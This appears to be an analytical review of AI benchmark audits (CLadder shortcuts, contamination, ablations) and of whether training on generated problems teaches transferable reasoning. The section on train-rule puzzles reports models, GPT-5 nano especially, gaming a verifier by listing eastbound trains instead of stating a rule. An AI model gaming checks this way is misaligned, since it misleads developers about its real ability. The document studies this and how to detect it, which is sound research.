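Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new CLadder items for the audit. As a shallow baseline, they trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many small decision trees. They gave it features such as the length of the question, the first, second and last probabilities, whether the first was larger than the second, and whether phrases such as "increase" or "less likely" appeared. They did not give it a description of the graph.

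The forest averaged 87% over repeated splits into training and test items. The table compares it with two language models, in percent. OLMo 3.1 32B is an open model that had probably seen little or no CLadder data.

| What the question is about | Random forest | OLMo 3.1 32B | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 50.0 | 56.9 | 94.5 |
| Effect on those treated | 99.0 | 47.5 | 81.6 | 88.6 |
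| Treatment effect | 96.8 | 97.3 | 96.2 | 99.6 |
| Overall probability | 93.8 | 54.5 | 82.8 | 98.9 |
| Explaining away (how two causes relate once their effect is known) | 92.2 | 70.1 | 97.4 | 98.3 |
| Correlation | 90.4 | 53.2 | 70.5 | 94.2 |
| Effect through an intermediate cause | 81.5 | 60.2 | 79.0 | 93.3 |
| Effect not through an intermediate cause | 81.2 | 70.7 | 80.2 | 89.6 |
| Which variables to adjust for | 62.2 | 51.4 | 82.4 | 92.4 |
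| What would have happened, under fixed rules | 48.6 | 63.2 | 70.1 | 94.0 |
| All items | 86.8 | 63.9 | 81.4 | 94.7 |

An overall score of 80% on CLadder is unimpressive, because a program that does no causal reasoning can beat it. Clarke and colleagues reasonably propose that language models should have to beat such a baseline.

The rows are more informative than the total. OLMo scored 97.3% on treatment effects without any training on CLadder, and Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, scored 87.6%. Models evidently compare the two numbers without learning to from this generator, so a high score on treatment effects doesn't indicate that a model has seen the generator's questions.

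Collider bias provides a better test. A collider is a common effect of two causes. For example, if talent and good looks both help people become famous, they may be correlated among famous people even though neither affects the other. CLadder's collider bias questions are about whether one such cause affects the other. The answer is always "no", or always "yes" if the question is whether it does *not* affect the other. The program that computes the answer uses only this wording, not the correlation shown in the item.

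This is the simplest regularity in the generator, and the forest exploits it perfectly. A language model that had learned CLadder's patterns should have learned this one too, but GPT-5.5 scored only 56.9% without reasoning. Even with reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored 58.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.7%.

The results for the bottom row of question types are also hard to reconcile with the audit's conclusion. These questions give fixed rules instead of probabilities. The forest did no better than chance on them, but GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 94.0% right, so it must have either worked through the rules or found a pattern that isn't among the forest's features.

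Reasoning also raised GPT-5.5's overall score by 13 points and GPT-5.2's by 15. A model that had learned to associate surface features with answers shouldn't need reasoning to use those associations. The gain fits better with models that attempt the calculation but often get it wrong when they have to answer immediately.

### Why an earlier check missed the pattern

CLadder had already passed a test for shortcuts. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, tried to predict the answers to 19 benchmarks from simple features of the questions, mostly counts of single words and pairs of neighbouring words. They measured success with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

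κ = (observed accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

Kappa is 0 when predictions are no better than chance and 1 when they are perfect. Nine of the 19 benchmarks had values above 0.2, and two, about corporate lobbying and spatial reasoning, were consistently above 0.6. Clarke and colleagues say these results put CLadder among the benchmarks least open to shortcuts. But if chance is 50%, the random forest's 86.8% accuracy gives a kappa of (0.868 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.74.

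The difference comes from the features and the classifier. In a count of single words, "42%" and "66%" are two different words. The count doesn't record which is larger or which came first, so swapping them reverses the correct answer but leaves the count unchanged. Counting pairs of words can capture a little of the order, but the classifier would still have to learn about each number separately.

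The words "increase" and "decrease" create a further problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues used logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds the weights up. Suppose we even gave it the comparison ready-made. Let *R* be 1 if the second probability is higher and 0 if it is lower, and let *I* be 1 if the question says "increase" and 0 if it says "decrease". The classifier answers "yes" when *c* + *aR* + *bI* is above zero, so it needs weights that satisfy all four rows:

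| Second probability | Question says | Correct answer | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | "increase" | Yes | *c* + *a* + *b* > 0 |
| Lower | "decrease" | Yes | *c* > 0 |
| Higher | "decrease" | No | *c* + *a* < 0 |
| Lower | "increase" | No | *c* + *b* < 0 |

Adding the first two requirements gives 2*c* + *a* + *b* > 0, and adding the last two gives 2*c* + *a* + *b* < 0, so no weights can satisfy all the requirements. A decision tree can handle this case because it can check the wording first and then treat the comparison differently in each branch.

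Pacchiardi and colleagues had warned that one- and two-word cues are only a small part of what a model might exploit. A low score from a shallow baseline rules out only the patterns that the baseline can represent. The forest did well partly because Clarke and colleagues had noticed the comparison and made it a feature. When they replaced their handmade features with the probabilities and a general-purpose BERT summary of the text, the forest's accuracy fell to 76%.

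Pacchiardi and colleagues also compared language models' scores on the items their classifier got right with their scores on the items it got wrong, as Gururangan and colleagues had done for inference data. They found moderate evidence that models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did better on the items the classifier got right, but noted that those items might just be easier.

Clarke and colleagues don't report this comparison for CLadder, but their totals limit the possible results. The forest got about 1,300 of the 9,866 items wrong, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning got about 520 wrong. Even if the forest also missed every item that GPT-5.5 missed, GPT-5.5 would still have solved about 780 of the forest's 1,300 missed items, or 60%. The patterns the forest learned therefore can't alone account for GPT-5.5's score.

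### Training on public items and testing on new ones

To see whether language models can learn the patterns the forest detected, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on CLadder's public data and tested them on the new items. Before fine-tuning, the models scored between 52% and 64%. After 2,000 training items all four scored above 80%, and after 16,000 all four scored above 94%, as high as GPT-5.5 with reasoning.

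Training rewarded only the final answer, and models ranging from 3 to 32 billion parameters improved at about the same rate. Clarke and colleagues regard the similar rates as a sign of superficial learning, since they would expect a large model to learn causal reasoning faster than a small one. Their suspicion is reasonable but unproven. As with inoculation, we would expect good results on new items from the same generator whether a model learned the skill or the labelling rule.

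Some of the new items may not have been new to the models either. For three question types, which together make up 15% of the test, the generator could make fewer than 1,200 different items with the chosen settings, so the test set includes all of them. Clarke and colleagues don't mention removing items that also occur in the public data.

GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.7% on the new items and between 94.1% and 95.2% on the four public collections, so it doesn't seem to be recalling individual answers. It may still have learned the generator's regularities. Even a completely fresh test set couldn't rule this out, because new items from the same generator follow those regularities too.

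One regularity differs between the public collections. In the "easy" collection, the story (coffee and alarms, for example) largely fixes the direction of each effect, and in the "hard" collection those directions are systematically reversed. A model that had memorised a direction for each story would do well on one collection and badly on the other. GPT-5.5 scored 94.2% on the easy items and 94.5% on the hard ones, so it isn't relying on that shortcut.

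### Were the closed models exposed?

It is plausible that models saw CLadder during training. Its public demonstration data contain 41,748 items, more than 20 other studies of language models have used the benchmark, and many public repositories hold copies, any of which could have ended up in a company's training data. Clarke and colleagues also cite a more direct sign of exposure. During work on another benchmark, CausalARC, OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being asked to.

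They also plot scores against release dates. The earliest models scored slightly above chance, and recent ones with reasoning regularly exceed 90%. CLadder has had more time to enter newer models' training data, but these models are also larger and better at nearly everything else, so either exposure to CLadder or general improvement could explain the trend. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released well after CLadder became public, scored only 70.6%.

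Nobody outside the companies has observed models being exposed to CLadder items, so the exposure remains an inference. Exposure also wouldn't prove that a model relies on a shortcut, because it may have read thousands of the items and still work out the answers. Keeping the generator private is the only remedy that doesn't depend on guessing what a company trained on.

### Deleting what the answer depends on

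Clarke and colleagues next tested whether models use the parts of an item that causal reasoning seems to require, by deleting the background, the description of the graph, or both. Five frontier models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points of overall accuracy.

A competent reader could often answer CLadder's questions without the graph, even though the same probabilities can formally have different answers under different graphs. When there is no confounder, the graph merely confirms that comparing the two groups is right. In other items, the choice of probabilities suggests which calculation is intended. If an item gives recovery rates separately for mild and severe cases, most people trained in statistics would guess that they should adjust for severity. The small drop therefore shows that the graph is nearly redundant in CLadder, which is a serious fault in a test of causal reasoning. It doesn't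 show how the models reached their answers when the graph was there.

A better version of the test would keep the numbers fixed and change the graph so that the correct answer changes. A model that ignores the graph would then answer incorrectly, whereas deleting the graph only removes information the model could have used.

In a second round, Clarke and colleagues deleted the first probability, the second probability, or all the probabilities and other given facts. The models' accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues argue that a model that was reasoning would have scored 50%, since nobody can calculate the answer from what remains.

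That would be true of a model that refused to guess. Suppose an item gives only the chance of recovery without a drug, which is 8%, and asks whether the drug increases it. The chance with the drug is probably higher than 8%, so "yes" is the better guess. If both probabilities were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, a reader who saw one of them and guessed this way would be right 75% of the time. The models scored between 61% and 71%.

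Two question types can be answered without the probabilities. The answer to a collider question depends only on the wording, and the items with fixed rules contain no probabilities. Together, these two types make up 14% of the test. A model that still got 90% of them right and guessed at random on the rest would score 0.14 × 90% + 0.86 × 50% = 56%.

When all the given information is removed, a model can still use common sense about the story. Above-chance accuracy is still evidence that the generator's labels are partly predictable from the remaining text. A sensible person forced to answer yes or no would use the same hints. Adding "there isn't enough information" as a third answer would make the test much more informative, because a model that follows the calculation should choose it.

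### Removing single words and changing names

Clarke and colleagues also removed one word or word fragment at a time from questions about overall probabilities and ran GPT-5.2 on each version 100 times. On one question, its accuracy was 100% with the full text and about 0% when they removed "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question, its accuracy was only 8% with the full text, and removing any one of several unimportant words raised it to almost 100%.

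A person wouldn't change their answer because of such an edit, so the model's answers are unreliable. But this brittleness doesn't show that the model used a shortcut, because a model that just compared two numbers would give the same answer with or without "hard". The audit lists the model as GPT-5.2, its label for the version without extended reasoning. That version got 75% of these questions right, compared with 99% with reasoning. It had to do several multiplications without writing anything down, so its answers may often have been close to guesses, which a tiny change could alter. Repeating the experiment with reasoning switched on would show whether the answers are still brittle.

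Yu and Zhou replaced names such as "smoking" and "cancer" with symbols such as X₁ and X₂ and left the probabilities unchanged. Across five small models, average accuracy on treatment effects fell from 72.0% to 61.3%. Nine larger open models lost an average of 6.7 points on the group of questions that includes treatment effects. Yu and Zhou conclude that models rely on remembered associations between familiar words.

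The models probably do use world knowledge, but the substitution also damaged some questions. One is about whether "X₂ coffee" will increase the chance of a ringing X₁. Another, as printed, replaces freckles with X₃ where their probability is given but with X₂ in the question itself, so the renamed question is about something else. Yu and Zhou point out that accuracy hardly changed on questions about plain correlations, or on items that already used nonsense words. But the small models were already near chance on both, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

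The models also had to answer with a single word. GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 94.1% of CLadder's public nonsense-word items right, and 95.2% of the items whose causal relationships defy common sense. At least one strong model can therefore do well without familiar words.

Xu and colleagues altered CLadder items more systematically, by turning each one into code, editing the code and translating it back into English. Models again scored lower, but some of the edits add an assumption that the model has to take into account, which makes the problem harder as well as less familiar.

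### CounterBench as a transfer test

The last part of the audit is a transfer test on CounterBench, a set of 1,200 yes-or-no questions that Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025) built independently. The questions use nonsense names, give rules that combine causes with "and", "or" and "not", and ask what would have happened if some event had been different. Half the answers are "yes".

The commercial models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which is chance. Clarke and colleagues take this as evidence that success on CLadder doesn't generalise. But their other results on the same set complicate the picture:

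| Model | CounterBench score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 50.3% |
| Random forest | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, before and after fine-tuning on CLadder | 50.5% → 59.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B, before and after | 50.4% → 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before and after | 50.8% → 68.9% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, before and after | 50.4% → 71.5% |

Training on 4,000 CLadder items transferred to CounterBench, and it transferred better in larger models, although size had made little difference on CLadder itself. The models may have learned some counterfactual reasoning, or CounterBench may share some of CLadder's regularities.

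The random forest's result makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. It scored 79.1% on CounterBench, which Clarke and colleagues describe as transfer from CLadder. The forest uses only surface features and can't reason about counterfactuals, so such features must also predict CounterBench's labels to a considerable degree. The high score is strange, because the forest scored only 48.6% on the CLadder questions that most resemble CounterBench's. The audit doesn't identify which features carried over, and until someone does, CounterBench is a poor choice for testing whether a model has learned a labelling rule or the skill.

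The commercial models' scores are just as puzzling. Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers, which may have lowered the scores of models that had no chance to reason first. But that can't explain GPT-5.5's score, which was 50.3% even when it could reason before answering. The same model got 94.0% of CLadder's similar questions right.

A model that gives the same answer to every question scores 50% on a balanced set. Yu and Zhou saw a small model do this on some of CLadder's nonsense-word items, always answering "no". GPT-5.5 may have done something similar if it consistently read the questions in a way their writers didn't intend. For example, a model that allows for unmentioned causes of an event might not conclude that the event wouldn't have happened without the stated cause. Counting GPT-5.5's "yes" and "no" answers would be enough to check this, and reading a few dozen of its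 explanations would show whether it had misunderstood the rules or failed to apply them.

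## Whether training on generated problems teaches the skill

Fine-tuning on CLadder raised four models' scores above 94%, but those scores don't show whether the models had learned causal reasoning. In some studies of other generators, such training also improved models' scores on tests written by people, while in others it produced large gains on the generator's own items and none elsewhere.

### What each training signal rewards

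The simplest way to train a model is to give it a problem with its answer and adjust it to make that answer more likely. Any pattern that predicts the answer helps the model do this, so it can learn the labelling rule instead of the skill, as BERT did on SimpleLogic.

If the generator can also write out a solution, the model can learn to produce the whole solution, and predicting the final label becomes only a small part of the task. But the model can still copy the usual layout of a solution and guess the parts that need thought. It is also shown only the generator's way of solving the problem.

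The third method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards from an automatic checker. In GRPO, a common version, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. An attempt with reward *R* gets the weight

*A* = (*R* − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct attempt about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is one reason to train on a mix of easy and hard problems.

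The checker usually scores only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same +1.7 reward as a correct derivation. Training therefore still rewards shortcuts that predict the label. The model can also learn to exploit faults in the checker, which isn't possible when it only copies known answers.

### From fictional families to Wikipedia

*Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Kabra, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for transfer. A multi-hop question requires the reader to combine several facts. One of the paper's generators, PhantomWiki, generates a fictional world of 25 people, an article about each, and questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?"

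They used three other generators. GSM-Infinite generates arithmetic word problems with 2 to 20 operations. The other two come from the library that Stojanovski and colleagues built, and produce questions about how two people in a family tree are related or which speakers in a group are lying. They trained each model by reinforcement learning on 10,000 items from one generator, using each item once.

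In their main experiments, Kabra and colleagues tested four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 500 questions from each of five multi-hop benchmarks, most of them based on Wikipedia. Each prompt contained all the necessary facts along with irrelevant paragraphs. Training on questions from any of the four generators improved scores on all five benchmarks, and the smallest models gained the most. After training on PhantomWiki, Qwen3-0.6B's F1 scores rose by 56% to 131% relative to their starting values, which were low (for example, 36 out of 100 on HotpotQA and 14 on MuSiQue).

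A labelling rule can't easily explain these gains. Any regularities linking arithmetic problems to their answers are unlikely to help a model find the name of a Tokyo ward in Wikipedia paragraphs. The invented worlds also contain no useful facts about the real one.

Training can also raise scores by teaching a model to put its answer where the scoring program looks for it. To measure this effect, Kabra and colleagues trained the same models, rewarding them only for placing an answer, right or wrong, between the required tags. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on HotpotQA from 2 to 43. Much of that model's improvement therefore did not come from better reasoning.

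The next table shows results from this control and another experiment, in which two models learned from GSM-Infinite's written solutions instead. Arithmetic scores are percentages, and HotpotQA scores are F1 out of 100.

| Model and test | Before training | Format reward only | Written solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, new arithmetic problems | 2 | – | 77 | 65 |
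| Qwen3-0.6B, HotpotQA | 36 | 38 | 40 | 48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, new arithmetic problems | 14 | – | 77 | 85 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HotpotQA | 59 | 64 | 58 | 67 |

For Qwen3-0.6B, 10 of the 12 points gained on HotpotQA remain after subtracting the effect of the format reward. For Qwen3-1.7B, only about 3 of the 7 points remain, and each score has a standard error of about 2 points. The larger model's results, at least when it trained on arithmetic, don't support Kabra and colleagues' conclusion that all of the Qwen3 models' improvement must come from learning to combine facts.

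Training on the written solutions taught the arithmetic well but transferred little. This is the most direct comparison of two training signals on the same problems, though other things changed too. Both models had already developed their own way of reasoning in earlier training. Reinforcement learning let them keep it, while training on the written solutions taught them to imitate a program's reasoning.

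Other results suggest the models were reasoning better and not just answering more neatly. Two of the benchmarks list the intermediate answers that each question requires, and these answers appeared more often in the models' reasoning as training went on. The models also improved on PhantomWiki and GSM-Infinite questions more complex than any in their training.

It's less clear that the models learned to combine facts. Puzzles about liars, arithmetic and family trees all helped with questions about Wikipedia, so the models may have learned something more general, such as working through a prompt carefully before answering. That would still be useful, but it isn't the skill each generator was meant to teach.

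Transfer was less consistent in two larger models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B. Kabra and colleagues had limited computer memory, so they cut the attempts per problem from 16 to 8 for Qwen3-4B and 4 for Qwen2.5-7B, which may have weakened the training. Phi-4-mini-reasoning also had only 8 attempts but still improved, so this may not be the whole explanation. The larger models also started with higher scores and had less room to improve.

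Models trained on questions from the benchmarks' own training sets still beat those trained on generated questions, and each benchmark's own questions helped most on that benchmark. The advantage of generated questions is that they cost almost nothing to make.

### Finding the rule that sorts the trains

*SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) uses generated problems that require induction rather than deduction. Each problem describes eastbound and westbound trains, and the model must find a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a long car". The generator chooses a hidden rule, then creates random trains and labels them with it until it has equal numbers of each kind. In the easiest puzzles, each eastbound train is paired with a westbound train that differs only in the features the rule mentions.

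Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on about 13,000 puzzles, with only the correct rule as the target and no reasoning steps. Qwen3-8B was trained in a similar way. The table shows percent accuracy before and after training.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| New train puzzles, easy | 7 → 54 | 14 → 43 |
| New train puzzles, hard | 0 → 5 | 0 → 6 |
| Similar puzzles about houses | 10.3 → 42.3 | 38.0 → 40.7 |
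| Family relationships (CLUTRR) | 25.5 → 32.1 | 19.6 → 20.6 |
| Logic exam questions (LogiQA) | 30.1 → 31.0 | 25.0 → 31.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.3 → 66.1 | 49.8 → 55.9 |
| High school statistics (part of MMLU) | 42.6 → 59.7 | 18.1 → 18.1 |

The house puzzles are the best transfer test here, because they require the same skill with a different vocabulary and structure. Llama improved by 32 points on them. Some of this could come from learning to write rules in the required programming language, since only 80% of its rules for the train puzzles were valid before training. But if 80% were also valid for the house puzzles, making every rule valid would have raised its score only from 10.3% to about 12.9% (10.3/0.8).

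Qwen gained 2.7 points on the house puzzles, which is within the margin of error for 500 puzzles. Both models ended up at about the same level, so the training may have taught Llama something Qwen could already do.

The gains on general benchmarks are harder to interpret. Qwen started at 18.1% on the statistics questions and 25.0% on LogiQA, while random guessing on four-option questions scores 25%. It probably wasn't answering in the form the scoring software required, and training on any consistently formatted set of questions and answers might have helped with that. A control like the format-only reward would show how much it helped. Llama's 17-point gain in statistics after training on the colours and lengths of train cars is also surprising and needs the same check.

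Helff, Omar and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on the basic puzzles rose from 0% to 84%, but the share of its answers that were valid rules also rose, from 54% to 97%. They stopped training at the seventh of 20 levels because the rewards collapsed.

The paper concludes that the order of the training puzzles matters and that putting easy ones first works best. The scores were 6.01 for easy-first, 5.99 for random order and 5.93 for hard-first, on a scale where solving all 1,000 test puzzles gives 20. Each puzzle is worth 0.02, so easy-first beat random order by one puzzle.

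### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

The same puzzles provide the clearest example of models exploiting a checker. Because a valid rule can take many forms, the program checks whether the model's answer labels each train in the puzzle correctly, rather than comparing it with the generator's rule word for word. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* that some models passed this check by naming the eastbound trains one by one.

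Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. The answers "a train is eastbound if it has a red car" and "train 0 is eastbound" both pass the original check. To tell them apart, the researchers renamed every train and car but kept their colours and other properties. After train 0 becomes train A, the first answer still works, but the second no longer applies to any train in the puzzle. The researchers counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check but failed after the renaming.

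The table shows some of the models' results on 1,000 puzzles. The second column of figures gives the percentage of the 250 hardest puzzles that each model truly solved.

| Model | Shortcuts on all 1,000 puzzles | Hardest puzzles truly solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 44 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0 | 2 |
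| OLMo 3.1 32B | 13 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 |

On the hardest puzzles, GPT-5 nano used a shortcut 184 times out of 250. The original check would have counted those answers as correct, so the model would have scored about 77% instead of 3%.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues found no shortcuts in models trained without verifiable rewards, though they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. Training with verifiable rewards doesn't always lead to shortcuts. OLMo 3 had this training and used none, while OLMo 3.1, which had more of it, used 13.

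They also suggest that models may spend extra reasoning on exploiting the checker. That happened to some extent, but most of the extra reasoning seems to have been useful. On the harder half of the puzzles, raising GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort from low to high added 82 shortcuts and about 210 real solutions.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that trained the same 7-billion-parameter model twice, changing only the checker. With the original checker, the reward began to diverge from the model's true performance halfway through training, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the checker that used renamed trains, the gap stayed close to zero. Each checker was tested in one run, on one type of puzzle, but the difference was large.

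Renaming doesn't prevent every shortcut. A model could list a full description of each eastbound train, such as "it has a short red car followed by a long blue one", and the list would still work after the names changed. Testing the answer on new trains would catch this, but it would also reject some legitimate answers, because several short rules can fit the trains in a puzzle and a model may find a different one from the generator's.

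Developers can look for such faults before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the checker, which means feeding it many unusual or deliberately wrong answers to see which ones it rewards. One faulty checker discussed in the paper tests code using only the tests the model can see.

### Knights, knaves and memorised answers

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both knights. If Ben were a knight, Ann would be one too, but her statement would be false, which is impossible. So Ben is a knave, and Ann is a knight because she told the truth.

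Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, generated puzzles with two to eight people and used them to fine-tune Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini. To measure memorisation, they changed one statement in a puzzle so that the answer also changed. Their score is

memorisation = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change)

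If a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles and still solves 50 of those 90 after the change, its score is 0.9 × (1 − 50/90) = 0.4. The fine-tuned models scored about 0.5 on eight-person training puzzles, so they were recalling many answers.

Yet the models' accuracy on new puzzles rose at the same time. Training on puzzles of one size also generally helped with smaller and larger ones. Memorising some answers evidently didn't stop the models from learning something more general.

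After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only the answers, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Guessing would solve 0.4%, since each puzzle has 2⁸ = 256 possible answers. If the model's errors on different people were independent, it would need to classify each person correctly about 92% of the time to reach 52%, since 0.52^(1/8) ≈ 0.92. A crude cue is unlikely to be that accurate, so asking for eight linked labels leaves much less room for shortcuts than asking a single yes-or-no question.

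However, all these puzzles came from the same generator, and one experiment suggests that some of the improvement was not in reasoning. Xie and colleagues trained Llama on puzzles with wrong answers, made by switching at least one person's role in each. Llama still improved, and they suggest that it learned from the roles that were still correct. But if every number of switches was equally likely, a five-person puzzle had three wrong roles on average, so only 40% of the roles were correct. Llama may have learned how to lay out an answer. GPT-4o mini did not improve when all the answers were wrong, so its gains from correct answers are better evidence of reasoning.

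The models' skill also depended on "knight" and "knave" having their usual roles in the puzzle. When these roles were explicitly reversed, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

With 10,000 puzzles, training on written-out steps generally worked better than training on answers alone. With 1,000 or fewer, Llama struggled to learn from the steps. GPT-4o mini learned less when the researchers shuffled the steps or replaced one with a step from another puzzle, so it was using more than their general appearance.

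### Stories about who saw what

*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) reports the most discouraging results. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe. One of the paper's three training sets, HiToM, contains stories that a program writes by filling in templates. In these stories, people enter and leave rooms and move objects. A first-order question asks where Ann thinks the object is, a second-order question asks where Ann thinks Ben thinks it is, and so on. The other two sets contain conversations and stories in more natural language.

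They trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on every combination of the three sets. Training on a set raised accuracy on that set from 44% to 83% for HiToM, from 27% to 92% for the conversations and from 58% to 85% for the stories. On OpenToM, another collection of stories about beliefs, the untrained model scored 59% and the trained models scored between 57% and 62%. Training on all three sets didn't help on OpenToM either.

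Training a model on the conversations did not make it better at listing which characters in those same conversations knew a fact. The task it trained on had two possible answers, and the model scored 27% on it before training. Reversing every answer would have raised that score to 73%, so much of the improvement may not have required tracking anyone's beliefs.

The results for different orders of belief are the best evidence of a shortcut. The table shows accuracy on HiToM in percent.

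| Trained on | 1st order | 2nd order | 3rd order | 4th order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66 | 48 | 29 | 34 |
| 1st order only | 75 | 57 | 38 | 28 |
| 4th order only | 35 | 53 | 73 | 86 |
| 1st to 3rd order | 73 | 78 | 87 | 94 |

After training on the first three orders, the model did best on the fourth, which it had never seen and which should be the hardest. Sarangi and Salam suspect that it exploited some regularity in the templates that becomes stronger at higher orders, but they don't identify it.

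The structure of such stories suggests one shortcut a model might learn. Suppose five people leave a room one at a time, and somebody moves the object after each departure. The correct answer to "Where does Ann think Ben thinks the object is?" is then the object's location when the first of the two left. A model could instead always give the object's location when the first of the five left. This is right whenever the question names that person, which happens in 1/5 of first-order questions, 2/5 of second-order, 3/5 of third-order and 4/5 of fourth-order questions.

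A model using this shortcut would score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The model trained only on fourth-order questions scored 35%, 53%, 73% and 86%, a similar pattern. The match doesn't prove that the model used this shortcut, and real HiToM stories may be more complicated, but it shows that templates can easily make the hardest questions the easiest to guess.

### Unseen questions from the same source

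All of these models did well on new items from the source they had trained on. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*Rethinking RL Evaluation*, 2025) asked how much such a result can reveal, using ordinary benchmarks instead of generated problems. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions, then gave both the test. The second copy has already seen every test question, so it should score much higher. The table shows the results, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B trained with reinforcement learning.

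| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on the training questions | Trained on the test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.8 | 74.4 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.1 | 91.8 |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 44.7 | 42.6 |
| HeadQA | 52.2 | 75.1 | 75.6 |

Seeing the test questions made almost no difference. Supervised training on MATH produced a much larger gap. The model that learned from worked solutions to the training questions scored 42.0%, and the one that learned from the test questions scored 64.2%.

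Chen and colleagues conclude that doing well on unseen questions is no longer a sufficient test of generalisation for reinforcement learning. Their results could equally be described as showing that models trained this way memorised hardly anything, which is a point in the method's favour. Both can be true, because a better answer format would carry over to the test questions just as well as a real skill or a regularity they share with the training questions.

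Training a model on a tenth of HeadQA's training questions raised its score from 52.2% to 72.2%, most of the total gain. A model is unlikely to learn that much of a subject from so few questions, so the training probably taught it to express knowledge it already had.

Chen and colleagues also trained a model on 2,000 closely related mathematics problems and tested it on problems that were progressively less similar. Its advantage over the untrained model fell from 17.5 points on the most similar problems to 0.8 on the next group and zero on the third. On the two most distant groups it did slightly worse than before training, which they call a harmful effect. The loss of the advantage is well supported, but each group had only 80 problems, so the largest drop below the untrained model, 2.5 points, amounts to two problems and could easily be chance.

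### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Model size | Training signal | Training items | Most distant tests | Result there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabra and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | Reinforcement learning | 10,000, seen once | Questions about Wikipedia text | Gains |
| Kabra and colleagues | 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Written solutions | 10,000 | HotpotQA | Little change |
| Helff, Omar and colleagues | 8 billion | Correct rule only | About 13,000 | General benchmarks | Gains, perhaps partly from format |
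| Xie and colleagues | 8 billion, and GPT-4o mini | Answers or written steps | 200 to 10,000, seen repeatedly | Puzzles of other sizes | Gains |
| Sarangi and Salam | 7 billion | Reinforcement learning | 900 to 2,700, seen up to ten times | Other theory-of-mind tests | No clear change |

The training signal alone can't explain the pattern. Reinforcement learning transferred in one study and failed in another, while supervised training on bare rules helped Llama with the house puzzles. The comparison on GSM-Infinite tests the signal directly, and reinforcement learning did better there than training on written solutions, but the comparison covers only two very small models from the same family.

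Model size may not explain the difference in results, because the studies don't isolate its effect. Qwen2.5-7B failed to transfer in the theory-of-mind study and was one of the two models with inconsistent gains in the multi-hop study. Another property of that model may have mattered, such as how well it performed before training. The two studies also used different problems and different amounts of training, and the multi-hop study allowed Qwen2.5-7B fewer attempts than the smaller models.

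The distance between training and test does not explain why the studies disagree, either. Arithmetic word problems seem further from Wikipedia than one set of stories about beliefs is from another, yet only the arithmetic transferred. Distance clearly can matter within a single study, as the test with increasingly different mathematics problems showed.

Combining three theory-of-mind sets didn't produce transfer, though more variety in the training data might still help. Three sets may be too few, and only one of them consisted entirely of templated stories. The multi-hop study used four generators but reports each one's effect separately, so its results don't show whether a mixture would do better.

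The number of items and repetitions could also matter. In the theory-of-mind study, the model trained on 900 items from each set up to ten times, while the multi-hop models trained on 10,000 different items once. Repetition makes it easier to learn the peculiarities of a small set. But it doesn't always prevent a model from learning more than those peculiarities, since the Knights and Knaves models also trained on their puzzles many times and still improved on new ones.

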